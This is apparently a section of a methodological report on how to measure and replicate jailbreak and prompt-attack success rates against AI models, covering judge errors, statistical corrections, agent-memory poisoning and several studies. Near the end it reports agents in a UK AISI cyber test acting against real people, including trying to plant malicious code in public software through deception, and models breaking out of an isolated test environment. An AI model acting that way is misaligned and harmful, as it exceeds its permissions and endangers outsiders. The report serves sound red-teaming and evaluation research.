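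Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points, though the abstract gives the largest drop as 30. For PAIR, an attack in which one language model repeatedly refines a prompt for another, the rate fell from 96% to 80%. The attacks ranked in the same order under both requirements.

The drop came from the judge, not from unreliable attacks. When Monteuuis and colleagues set the judge's temperature to 0, which makes its verdicts repeatable, the drop disappeared. When they raised it to 1, the ten-verdict rate for one multi-turn attack fell from 86% to 32%. Two teams using the same judge at different temperatures could therefore publish very different rates for the same attack.

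The size of these effects is uncertain. The results section describes a set of 10 prompts, but the confidence intervals in the appendix are calculated for 1,000. If there were only 10, the intervals are far too narrow.

Requiring unanimity can also discard real successes. Suppose a response is harmful and the judge recognises this 90% of the time. The chance of ten "harmful" verdicts in a row is $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, so the rule would usually reject the response. Setting the temperature to 0 avoids this problem by making the judge consistent, but the judge can still make the same mistake every time.

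### What a mistaken judge does to the rate

A judge can make two kinds of mistake. Its *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of real successes that it recognises, and its *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, then real successes contribute $\text{TPR} \times \alpha$ to the measured rate, and failed attacks contribute $\text{FPR} \times (1-\alpha)$. The expected result is

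$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

Suppose the true rate for the bank's assistant is 5%, so that two of the 40 attacks succeeded. The judge recognises both but wrongly counts 10% of the 38 failures as successes. On average it reports $2 + 3.8 = 5.8$ successes, a rate of 14.5%. This is close to the 6 in 40 that the bank's team reported, so their 15% could come from an assistant whose true rate is only 5%.

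The judge adds 9.5 percentage points here, while the standard error from sampling 40 objectives is 5.6 points. The 95% Wilson interval for 6 successes in 40 runs from 7.1% to 29.1% and excludes the true rate, because it is calculated as if every verdict were correct. Testing more objectives would narrow the interval but would not remove the judge's bias.

This judge is right about 90% of the time, whereas a judge that labelled every attack a failure would be right 95% of the time. When successes are rare, high overall accuracy is weak evidence that a judge can measure them.

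False positives matter most for well-defended targets, because nearly every attempt is a failure that the judge could wrongly mark as a success. They also make improvements look smaller. If the bank halved the true rate from 10% to 5%, this judge's measured rate would fall only from 19% to 14.5%.

Successes that the judge misses lower the reported rate. *Catching One in Five*, a 2026 analysis of judges for agents that handle transactions, works with a judge that recognises about a fifth of failure patterns. It argues that a reported rate of 0% from such a judge can't bound the true rate without independent human data. If all 40 attacks on the bank's assistant appeared to fail, a perfect judge would give a 95% upper bound of 7.2%. If the bank knew its judge caught only one success in five, the bound would be 36%. If it didn't know how many the judge missed, it couldn't calculate a bound.

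Best-of-K counting makes a false positive much more likely, because each extra attempt is another chance for the judge to make one. Suppose a model never complies with a harmful request, but its judge wrongly flags 1% of responses. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one flag in 392 responses is 98%, the same as for a model that complies 1% of the time and is judged without error. A judge's errors on similar responses are probably correlated, so the chance would grow more slowly with more attempts. Even so, a high best-of-K rate from an unchecked judge is weak evidence that the attack works.

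### When people check the verdicts

The largest human check of this kind suggests that judges often misjudge the responses that determine the success rate. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 human labels for responses to 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. The responses came from four open models under five attack methods, including making the request directly. People rated each response from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves, and paid labellers did the rest. A check of 90 of the paid assignments found 95% agreement on whether a response was harmful.

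They then compared four widely used judges with the human labels. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. For plain requests, the HarmBench judge's accuracy was 45% on one model and 58% on another. Combining judges didn't solve the problem, because for some requests they agreed almost unanimously on the wrong label.

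People labelled only the responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, so these figures don't show that judges do no better than chance on red-teaming transcripts in general. The screening removed the obvious refusals, which are easy to classify. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 responses, a judge could classify 950 plain refusals correctly, guess on the other 50, and be right 97.5% of the time. The guesses would still decide most of the reported successes.

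The human labels also show how often the screening judge was wrong, although the paper contradicts itself here. It describes 1,437 responses as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, but gives the percentages in reverse, as 78% and 22%. The counts are more plausible, because the paper also reports that responses became less common at each step up the five-point scale, so the top three ratings can't account for more than 60% of them. If the counts are right, only about 22% of the responses that the screening judge flagged were harmful.

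Errors on this scale can change which attack looks best. In one comparison, Best-of-N, an attack that makes small random changes to a request and retries it up to 10,000 times, had the highest reported success rate of the attacks tested. It had the lowest after Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged responses that were really harmful. Their correction can only lower a rate, because nobody labelled the responses that the screening judge had passed as harmless, so any real successes the judge missed remain uncounted.

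They recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first, so that a person or a better judge can look for one that is really harmful.

### The same responses with a different evaluator

Many companies test their systems with a *vulnerability scanner*, software that sends a large set of ready-made attacks and reports a success rate for each kind. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) ran 25 attack categories from Garak, a popular open-source scanner, against Mistral Small, Command A and GPT-5 mini, and collected about 23,000 pairs of prompts and responses. They judged each response twice, once with Garak's own evaluators and once with a language model, Grok 4.1. Most of Garak's evaluators look for fixed words or patterns, so they can count a refusal as a successful attack if it doesn't contain an expected phrase.

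The two sets of verdicts differed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of responses in six of those. In a category about misleading claims, they differed on 97%. Random errors would not produce so many disagreements, so the two evaluators probably used different definitions of success.

Disagreement alone doesn't show which evaluator is right. Erez and colleagues used a third model, GPT-5.2, as a reference in the 22 unstable categories. Garak's evaluators matched it 72% of the time, and Grok matched it 89%. The first author also labelled 200 responses by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them. The reference is therefore reasonable but imperfect, and the check on it relies on one person's labels.

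The most accurate arrangement replaced Garak's evaluators with a language model in only 17 of the 22 categories. In four categories, Garak's own evaluators agreed with the reference more often. In one of these, which tests whether a model repeats text from its training data, Garak agreed with the reference 88% of the time and Grok 79%. A majority vote of three language models reached 88% agreement overall, slightly below Grok alone.

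Erez and colleagues report that success rates could shift by up to 33 percentage points in either direction depending on the evaluator. This is closer to a worst case than to a typical shift. They set the margin equal to the share of verdicts on which the evaluator and the reference disagreed, and the rate moves that far only if all the disagreements are in the same direction. If half are false successes and half are missed ones, the rate stays the same, but a bank that used the scan to decide what to fix would still have a list that includes false successes and omits real ones.

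### Correcting the rate

If the judge's error rates are known, the bank can solve the earlier equation for the true rate:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{ASR} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. With a measured rate of 15%, a true-positive rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of 10%, it gives an estimated true rate of $0.05/0.90$, or 5.6%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same relationship to set a pass mark. If the bank will tolerate a true rate of 5%, the rate measured with this judge should be no higher than 14.5%.

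People estimate the judge's error rates by labelling some responses themselves and comparing their labels with the judge's. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in both the test and these labels. In one of its examples, an interval narrower than 10 percentage points requires about 200 human labels, even with unlimited test cases.

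The correction would remove the bias, but the bank still couldn't tell whether it has a problem. Suppose it estimated the judge's false-positive rate from 100 failed attacks that people had labelled. Even if it knew that the judge missed no successful attacks, the corrected rate of 5.6% would have a 95% interval from 0% to about 19%.

The correction can also make the estimate worse when the judge is poor. The denominator, $\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$, is close to zero for a judge that flags harmful and harmless responses almost equally often, and dividing by it magnifies small errors. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that comparisons between models are especially prone to error. In a test on biology questions, one judge's denominator was 0.09 for answers from one model and 0.38 for answers from another. Using one set of error rates for both models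 saves labelling effort, but it could then produce a confident, wrong answer about which model was better. These tests measured knowledge and did not involve attacks, but the same mathematics applies to both.

The bank can avoid some of this uncertainty for objectives that a program can check, such as whether money moved. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within agreed limits, uses a program to confirm violations and a language-model judge to look for others. Because the judge flags too much, *ScopeBench* reports the confirmed violations as a minimum alongside the combined rate, and uses the corrected rate only to check how much the judge affects the results.

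### When can two rates be compared?

A comparison can be unfair even when the same judge scores both targets. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if, for example, the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates are 76% and 16% for one system but 90% and 30% for the other. The rates might differ because one system phrases its refusals in a way that the judge misreads. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed this with Claude 2.1, whose safe responses their judges often marked as harmful.

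Changing the judge can even reverse the ranking of two models. In results from the same researchers, a rule-based judge gave an attack a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%. A buyer who wanted the more resistant model would choose Haiku based on the first judge's rates and Sonnet based on the second's.

Two rates can support a claim about which target is safer if they meet four conditions:

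- They use the same counting rule, including the number of attempts and what happens when only some of them succeed.
- They describe the same population of attackers' goals, and the attackers have comparable access and resources.
- They use the same definition of success, whoever or whatever applies it.
- The judge's error rates are similar for both targets, or the researchers have measured them separately and corrected for the difference.

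A comparison of two attack methods needs the last condition too, because some attacks produce garbled responses that judges tend to misread as harmful.

None of this requires identical procedures. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a test of offensive language in Canada would need different materials in English and French, but could still use the same definition of offensive language for both.

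### Reading all forty transcripts

In a small study, one person can read every transcript. At ten minutes each, the bank's 40 transcripts would take less than seven hours, and the bank would no longer need to estimate the judge's error rates. In the example with a true rate of 5%, that person would find that about four of the six reported successes were failures.

The reader should also go through the 34 apparent failures, because checking only the six flagged transcripts removes false positives but doesn't find missed successes. Hiding the model's verdict from the reader also helps, since they may otherwise be inclined to agree with it.

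Human readers make mistakes too. If a reader wrongly marks 5% of failed attacks as successes, a true success rate of 5% becomes a measured rate of almost 10%. Two people can reduce this risk by labelling the transcripts independently and discussing any differences. Their disagreements often show that the team never decided what counts as a success. For instance, the bank has to decide from its own policy whether the assistant has failed if it offers to waive a fee but the waiver never goes through. It then has to check the account records as well as the transcript.

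Reading every transcript becomes impractical as the number of attempts grows. Forty objectives with 25 attempts each produce 1,000 transcripts, which would take about 170 hours to read at the same pace. The team could instead read the flagged transcripts for each objective until it confirms one success, then read a random sample of the rest to estimate how many successes the judge missed. Even if the team read every transcript and made no mistakes, there would still be sampling error from using only 40 objectives. If it confirmed success on two of them, the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate would be 1.4% to 16.5%.

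## Does the result survive replication with other tools, models and teams?

Even if the bank has read all 40 transcripts and is confident in its count, the result comes from one team using one set of tools on one version of the assistant. Another team might get a different result, and what the difference means depends on how much of the setup that team changed.

### Three ways to do a study again

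The bank could *rerun* the study with the same attack text, assistant and judge. It could *repeat* the study with the same method and 40 new objectives. Or it could commission an *independent test* of the same claim, in which a different team chooses its own objectives, attack methods and judge. A rerun isn't strictly a replication, because it adds no new objectives or attacks.

| | What changes | What a different result may reveal | What the same result leaves open |
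|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Only chance variation, if the team controls everything else | Luck, an unrecorded setting or a changed model | Whether other objectives or attacks would give a similar rate |
| Repeat | The objectives | An unusually easy or hard first set | Whether the rate depends on the method, the judge or the team |
| Independent test | Objectives, methods, judge and team | A conclusion that held for only one way of testing | Weaknesses that both teams missed |

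An independent test gives the best evidence that a conclusion generalises, but if it disagrees with the original study, the reason may be impossible to find because so much has changed. It makes sense to rerun the original study first, because this takes little effort and there are only a few possible causes if the result doesn't hold. A successful rerun is still weak evidence about other attacks.

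Small studies often disagree by chance. If the assistant's true success rate is 15% and two teams each test 40 independent objectives, their counts will differ by four or more successes over a quarter of the time. A second result of 10 in 40 would therefore not contradict the first result of 6 in 40.

### Rerunning attacks that worked

Rerunning the bank's six successful attacks helps to show whether it has six specific holes or a general weakness. All six attacks would work again if the holes were specific, but only about one would if a general weakness gave every attack a 15% chance of success.

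More generally, let $p$ be the probability that an attack succeeds, which varies from attack to attack. An attack enters the rerun only if it succeeds the first time, which has probability $p$, and it then succeeds again with probability $p$. The expected success rate in the rerun is

$$r = \frac{\mathbb{E}[p^2]}{\mathbb{E}[p]}.$$

The rerun rate equals the original rate if every attack has the same success probability $p$, but it is much higher if a few attacks work reliably and the rest almost never work.

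In the Arena, only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but at least half of the successful ones worked again when Dziemian and colleagues reran them. If all attempts had been equally likely to succeed, only about 0.5% of the reruns would have worked. Participants therefore found some fairly reliable attacks among thousands of attempts that had almost no chance of working.

Attacks that broke the robust models worked again on rerun about as often as attacks that broke some far more vulnerable models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 VL.

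Dziemian and colleagues reran each attack only once per model, and they acknowledge that a single run can be unreliable. The Opus sample was also small, at 44 attacks. If half of them worked again, the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate on rerun would be 36% to 64%.

Rerunning only the attacks that succeeded can make a system look improved when it isn't. Suppose each of the bank's six attacks works half the time, and the supplier installs a fix that does nothing. When the bank reruns them, there is a 66% chance that no more than three will succeed, so the fix will often seem to have at least halved the problem. The bank can avoid this mistake by rerunning the attacks several times on both the old and new versions.

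The Arena's rerun partly reproduced the ranking of models. Opus 4.5 remained the most robust: when the organisers ran all 2,679 attacks in the set against it, 2.5% succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been by far the most vulnerable model in the competition, but in the rerun 45% of attacks succeeded against it, compared with 53% against Qwen3 VL and 51% against Amazon's Nova 1 Premier.

These rates include attacks that had already succeeded against the same model, which matters most for Opus. Its 2.5% rate represents about 67 successes, and at least 22 of them came from the 44 attacks that had already worked on it. Without those 44, its rate would be at most about 1.7%.

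### Changing the agent framework

"Framework" has two meanings in this field. An *agent framework*, such as LangChain or LlamaIndex, is software for building an agent and is therefore part of the target. A *red-teaming framework*, such as PyRIT, Garak or Promptfoo, generates, runs and scores attacks, so changing it alters the test rather than the target.

Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *MemForm*, ran the same attacks on agents built with LangChain and with LlamaIndex. The agents had a long-term memory and turned past experiences into a written policy that they used in later tasks. The attacks interfered with this process in five ways, such as adding made-up experiences or changing the order in which the agent processed real ones.

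An attack succeeded if it made the agent choose the attacker's preferred action. Pan and colleagues counted only tasks that the agent had handled correctly both with no memory and with an untampered memory. They tested six models in two answer formats, multiple-choice and free-form. The table gives success rates averaged over the five kinds of attack, with 95% intervals.

| Model | Multiple choice, LangChain | Multiple choice, LlamaIndex | Free-form, LangChain | Free-form, LlamaIndex |
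|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 84.0% (81.7–86.2) | 80.9% (78.5–83.3) | 87.1% (84.5–89.6) | 88.5% (86.1–90.8) |
| GLM-5.2 | 71.7% (68.8–74.3) | 69.0% (66.1–71.8) | 79.4% (76.1–82.7) | 79.5% (76.2–82.6) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 67.3% (64.5–70.1) | 65.7% (62.8–68.5) | 70.7% (67.5–74.0) | 71.0% (67.7–74.1) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 58.8% (55.9–61.8) | 57.8% (54.6–60.9) | 65.0% (61.0–68.9) | 63.6% (59.6–67.7) |
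| Qwen3.8 Flash | 52.6% (49.6–55.7) | 50.3% (47.2–53.2) | 61.9% (58.1–65.6) | 64.6% (61.1–68.2) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 35.2% (32.3–38.2) | 36.7% (33.9–39.6) | 49.0% (45.2–52.8) | 46.8% (42.9–50.5) |

Switching frameworks changed each average by at most 3.1 percentage points. The models ranked in the same order on multiple-choice tasks. On free-form tasks, DeepSeek and Qwen swapped places, but their intervals overlap in both frameworks. Results for individual kinds of attack changed more, by up to 9.8 points.

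This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Pan and colleagues used the same cases, prompts and memory design in both agents. They therefore treat the result as evidence that the weakness isn't specific to LangChain, and don't claim that it applies to every kind of memory.

Some of the measurements may not be independent. For attacks that added made-up experiences, 9 of the 12 pairs of success rates are identical to one decimal place. Pan and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and stored model responses to reuse when the input was the same. If both frameworks sent identical text to a model, the second run may have reused responses from the first. This is a guess about these nine pairs, but Pan and colleagues give the same warning about another of their experiments.

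Changing the memory design made far more difference than changing the framework. Pan and colleagues tested several rules for updating the memory against an attack that altered only the order of the agent's experiences. When the agent gave more weight to recent experiences, the attack succeeded 99.3% of the time on DeepSeek and 58.0% on Claude. When the agent processed all the experiences together, the rates were 0.0% and 1.7%. When the memory kept every experience separate, changing the order had no effect in any of 209 cases.

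If the bank's supplier rebuilds the assistant in another agent framework, the new framework's name is therefore a poor guide to whether the old result still applies. The bank needs to know whether the supplier also changed the assistant's memory system, tools or system prompt.

### Changing the red-teaming framework

Red-teaming frameworks differ in more than their attacks. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, describe the best-known ones while introducing a competing product from their company, Dreadnode. Microsoft's PyRIT is a toolkit for programmers, who combine multi-turn attacks, converters that reword or encode a request, and scorers that judge the response. NVIDIA's Garak is a vulnerability scanner, and Promptfoo runs tests users define in a configuration file.

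If the bank ran PyRIT and Garak on its assistant and got attack success rates of 30% and 10%, the gap could come from the attacks, the number of attempts or the judge. The bank could check whether the judges contribute to the gap by having each framework's judge score the other framework's transcripts. Judges alone can produce a large gap, as Erez and colleagues found with Garak.

Dreadnode's tool adds another source of variation, because the user describes a goal in ordinary language and an AI agent chooses and runs the attacks. In the company's own case study, it had a success rate of about 85% against Meta's Llama Scout. The agent might choose different attacks if given the same request again, so a rerun needs a record of the agent's actions as well as the user's request. Dheekonda and colleagues say their system logs every interaction.

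Agreement between two frameworks would rule out some explanations, such as a bug in one framework's code for sending attacks. It is weaker evidence when the frameworks share parts, as they often can. Dreadnode's library includes some of PyRIT's converters for role-play, encoding and translation. Both also offer Tree of Attacks with Pruning, a published method in which a language model explores many versions of an attack and drops the weak ones. If role-play worked on the bank's assistant with both tools, the two tests might have used essentially the same attack.

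Two frameworks can produce the same wrong rate because they share a judge. The judge in the earlier example, which turns a true rate of 5% into a measured 14.5%, would make both results wrong by about the same amount, however different the attacks were.

Comparing which objectives each framework achieved is more useful than comparing their rates. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting how many animals appear in both. If framework A achieves $n_A$ objectives, framework B achieves $n_B$, and $m$ of these are the same, the corresponding estimate of all the achievable objectives is

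$$\widehat{N} = \frac{n_A\,n_B}{m}.$$

Say framework A achieves 10 of the bank's 40 objectives and framework B achieves 8, with 4 in common. B then achieves 40% of the objectives that A does. If B's 8 are also 40% of all achievable objectives, there are 20 in total. Together the two frameworks achieve 14, so about six remain undiscovered.

Now suppose B uses many of A's templates, so that 7 of its 8 successes are on objectives that A also achieved. The estimate drops to 11.4, and the two frameworks together achieved 11, so the bank would conclude that it had found almost everything. Both frameworks also tend to achieve the easy objectives, which adds to the overlap, so the estimate is usually too low even when they share no templates.

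### Changing the people

The 50 most active of the Arena's 464 participants made about 88% of the attempts and had about the same share of the successes. If $s_i$ is participant $i$'s share of the attempts, $1/\sum_i s_i^2$ is the number of equally active people who would produce the same concentration. For the Arena, that number is at most about 64.

Individual participants also strongly influenced which weaknesses were found. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios, and four of the groups each came from a single person. Without those four people, the competition might have missed all four groups.

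The ranking of models depends less on individual attackers. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and attacks did not clearly succeed more often against the models with more attackers. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking, because the organisers gave the models random names. But the number of attackers doesn't show how skilled they were.

The bank's result comes from one team, so it can't be used to estimate how much teams differ. If a second team attacked the same 40 objectives, comparing the two results would give a first indication. The teams would need to work separately, because a second team that had seen the first team's successful attacks would probably try them too.

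A team's findings may also depend on its instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. The instructions ranged from one sentence to more than 500 words, and some never defined what counted as harm.

They then tested how much such differences matter, using language models in place of human red-teamers. They took instructions from five real exercises and had a model rewrite them for three types of harm, each at three levels of detail, which gave 45 sets. The same model wrote 100 attacks from each set, and an automated method refined them against five open-weight models (which anyone can download). A language model judged the 20,812 usable responses.

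| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Harm named broadly / more narrowly / very specifically | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

Naming the harm more specifically had different effects across models and types of harm. On GLM-5.2, attacks aimed at physical harm in general succeeded 13.9% of the time, but only 5.3% succeeded when the instructions named one specific lethal harm, perhaps because the model's safeguards are strongest for the most notorious requests.

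The results for examples and definitions are the least certain. Each of the five original exercises either included them or didn't, so the comparison is between five documents that also differ in other ways, and adding more attacks can't fix that. Feffer and colleagues found the same patterns when they repeated the experiment with a more capable model writing the instructions and attacks, but they started from the same five exercises.

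They also conclude that instructions account for nearly as much variation as the choice of target. In their statistical model, a typical change of target would raise a 17% success rate to about 21%, and a typical change in the type of harm would raise it to about 20%. But three of their five targets were Mistral models. In the Arena, which covered a wider range of developers, attacks succeeded 17 times as often against the most vulnerable model as against the most robust, so the choice of target can matter much more than this experiment suggests.

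Feffer and colleagues argue that a success rate can't be interpreted without knowing what instructions the red team was given. That seems too strong for the average rate, because most of the differences in the table are smaller than the 5.6-point standard error of a study with 40 objectives and a 15% rate. The argument is more convincing for coverage, since a team that the bank told to look for data leaks may never try to obtain a fraudulent transfer. We don't yet know whether human red-teamers respond to instructions in the same way, and Feffer and colleagues say that their simulations can't replace a study of people.

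### Why outsiders often can't repeat a study

The simplest obstacle to replication is missing material. Baek and colleagues warn that released code or data may be incomplete or may not run, and that a release doesn't show that anyone has reproduced the result. They also say that incomplete records of a run limit reproducibility. To rerun an attack on the bank's assistant, for example, a team would need to know what the account-lookup tool returned at each step, as well as what the attacker typed.

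Settings can matter just as much. A researcher who sent the Arena's attacks to the same model through an ordinary paid account might face filters that were off during the competition, and so get a lower success rate.

Researchers often have good reasons to withhold the attack text. The attacks that beat Opus 4.5 also worked well on every other model in the rerun, so publishing them would give criminals attacks that work. It would also let every developer train against them, which would spoil them for later tests.

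As a compromise, the Arena's organisers published the scenarios and the code for running and judging attacks, but withheld nearly all the attack text. Each developer received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models. The British and American government institutes received everything, and other researchers can ask the organisers to test a model on the full set.

This arrangement lets outsiders attack the same scenarios with their own methods and see whether they reach similar conclusions, which is the more valuable kind of check. They can't verify the published rates without the organisers' help. The two institutes could, but both advised on the competition's design and employ some of the paper's authors, so neither is fully independent.

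The organisers published 95 attacks that had beaten Qwen, chosen because they had failed on every closed model. This limits the danger of publishing them, but it makes the set unsuitable for testing closed models such as Claude or GPT, where almost none can be expected to succeed.

Feffer and colleagues also withhold their attacks from the public but offer them to researchers and to the safety teams of affected developers. For instructions too sensitive to publish, they suggest describing the main features, such as length, examples and the type of harm. The bank could describe its attacks in the same way, publish its objectives, settings and results for each objective, and show the transcripts to a second team under a confidentiality agreement.

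Even an open study can become impossible to rerun, because a developer can update a model without changing its name or withdraw it altogether. Researchers can avoid this by keeping a copy of an open-weight model, but they still need to record how they ran it. Feffer and colleagues compressed GLM-5.2 to fit their hardware, which may have weakened its safeguards, so they released the modified software they used to run it.

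A stored model can also serve as a control. Suppose the bank reruns its attacks after a year and the success rate has fallen from 15% to 5%. The assistant or the bank's testing software may have changed. If the bank had also run the attacks on a stored open-weight model both times, a similar fall in that model's rate would suggest that the software had changed. If that rate had stayed the same, chance or a change in the assistant would be more likely explanations.

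## When is a small study enough?

Some conclusions don't depend on a rate, so a small sample doesn't weaken them. Suppose the supplier of the bank's assistant claims that the assistant cannot reveal another customer's balance. If the team gets it to do so once, and the account records confirm that the balance was real, the claim is false, however many other attempts fail.

The failure must be real. A judge that wrongly flags 10% of failed attacks has a 99% chance of flagging at least one of 40 transcripts, even if the assistant never does anything wrong, so one unchecked flag is very weak evidence of a failure. But a person can check the flag by reading the transcript, which takes minutes, and running the attack again. This is far less work than measuring a failure rate. The refutation applies only to the version the team tested, since the supplier may later fix the flaw.

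### Problems that nobody had listed

Calculating a success rate requires a list of objectives, and exploratory red teaming starts without such a list. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise comparisons between success rates, so their criticism doesn't apply to a study that reports a new kind of failure without giving a success rate.

Suppose a bank's red team is trying to get the bank's AI assistant to waive fees and notices that the assistant reads out staff's private notes about customers. The bank should fix that whether it happens in 2% of conversations or 60%. The team can't infer from this discovery how many other flaws remain, but it can use the discovery to decide where to look next.

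One incident can also justify a much larger search. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic responded by reviewing 141,006 of its own evaluation runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed.

### Ten runs out of 122

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, gives a recent example of an unexpected discovery. AISI was measuring how well AI agents could find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. This was not a red-teaming study, because nobody was trying to make the agents misbehave. AISI ran seven models on two such networks, for a total of 122 runs. In 10 runs, agents went outside the exercise and acted against real people and organisations, in the worst case by trying to get malicious code into public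 software through deception. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

That was enough to refute an assumption behind the test, that models with alignment training didn't need to be told to leave outsiders alone. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, but had not given them that instruction. Until then, the need for it had not been clear. One run would have been enough to show that relying on the training was unsafe. AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access, and it is adding monitoring that can block actions during a test.

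Ten in 122 is 8.2%, but that figure combines very different results, so quoting it as the rate at which AI agents attack strangers would be misleading. AISI gives the number of runs for the two models involved. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the count for the company's own model, Mythos 5, and the remaining figures can be worked out by subtraction.

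| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The 8.2% depends on how AISI divided the runs among the models. If each model had received the same number of runs and behaved as in the table, the overall figure would have been 3.4%.

The conditions were also unlike ordinary use. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous activity, and the public cannot buy either model without them. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear to have no legitimate solution. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break the rules, but some agents broke them even with the correct prompt.

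The runs were also not independent, because later agents found and reused accounts and other material that an earlier agent had left online. An ordinary confidence interval would therefore be too narrow, even for this one test. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere, only that it was "possible, sustained, and new".

Follow-up work in October 2026 found a much higher rate on a narrower question. Anthropic restarted models from a particular point in the transcript of the attack. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The 83% does not account for everything that had to happen before an agent reached that point, so, like the 8.2%, it is not a deployment rate.

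The replays help to show that the original attack was more than a fluke. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, recreated the test in simulation and saw similar problems in models from several developers. Mythos 5 often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. That makes it harder to dismiss the incident as a model playing along with an exercise.

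### When nearly every attack works

A small study can also measure a rate usefully if the rate is very high. When all $n$ independent attacks succeed, the one-sided 95% lower bound on the success rate is $0.05^{1/n}$, which is one minus the upper bound when all $n$ fail. The lower bound is 94.2% for 50 successes in 50 attempts and 86% for 20 in 20. Five successes in five attempts are enough to show that the rate is above half.

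A small study can be enough even when the rate isn't extreme, if the bank only needs to know whether the rate exceeds a limit. Suppose the bank decided in advance not to launch an assistant that fails on more than 5% of objectives. If the true rate were exactly 5%, six or more of 40 attacks would succeed only 1.4% of the time. So if six attacks succeed and a person confirms them all, the bank has good reason to stop the launch, even though it can't tell whether the true rate is 7% or 29%.

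Clearing the assistant takes more data. The bank would need to test 59 objectives with no successes to show at the same confidence level that the rate is below 5%. A study of 40 objectives could show that the assistant fails this standard, but is too small to show that it meets it.

### Fifty prompts against DeepSeek R1

In early 2025, Cisco and researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tested DeepSeek R1, a newly released reasoning model. They drew 50 prompts at random from the 400 in HarmBench and ran an automatic jailbreaking algorithm on each, with the model's temperature set to 0. The algorithm found a jailbreak for all 50. Software and people checked the results. The assessment cost less than $50.

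Fifty prompts were plenty for this result. Unlike the bank's team, Cisco drew its sample at random from a defined population, HarmBench's 400 prompts, so the lower bound of 94% applies to that whole set. Allowing for the set's size raises the bound slightly. If the algorithm failed on 22 or more of the 400 prompts, a random sample of 50 would have less than a 5% chance of missing all of those failures. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that the algorithm could jailbreak R1 on at least 379 of the 400.

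That conclusion is about one attack method and one set of prompts. Cisco counted a prompt as a success if the algorithm found any jailbreak for it, and didn't report how many tries that took, so the 100% is not the success rate for a single attempt.

News reports made the result sound broader. The algorithm applied one jailbreak method to 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, and R1 failed each time. Fortune (2025) wrote that the model had failed every test after researchers "bombarded" it with 50 common jailbreak prompts, which sounds like 50 different methods. Gizmodo's *DeepSeek Gets an 'F' in Safety From Researchers* expressed the rate as a grade and called R1 the least secure mainstream model to undergo this type of test so far.

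Whether 50 prompts are enough to show that R1 was worse than a rival depends on the rival. Cisco tested six models, which SecurityWeek lists. Capacity reports attack success rates of 26% for OpenAI's o1 and 36% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Futurism reports 96% for Meta's Llama 3.1. If every model received the same 50 prompts, R1 gave way on 37 that o1 withstood, and the reverse never happened. That difference is too large to be due to chance. But R1 gave way on only two prompts that Llama withstood, which is too few to show that R1 was worse.

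Cisco also suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods, including reinforcement learning for reasoning, "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". The test couldn't establish a cause, and comparing the models offers little support for this explanation. The other reasoning model, o1, resisted attacks far better than R1, while Llama, which isn't a reasoning model, did nearly as badly as R1.

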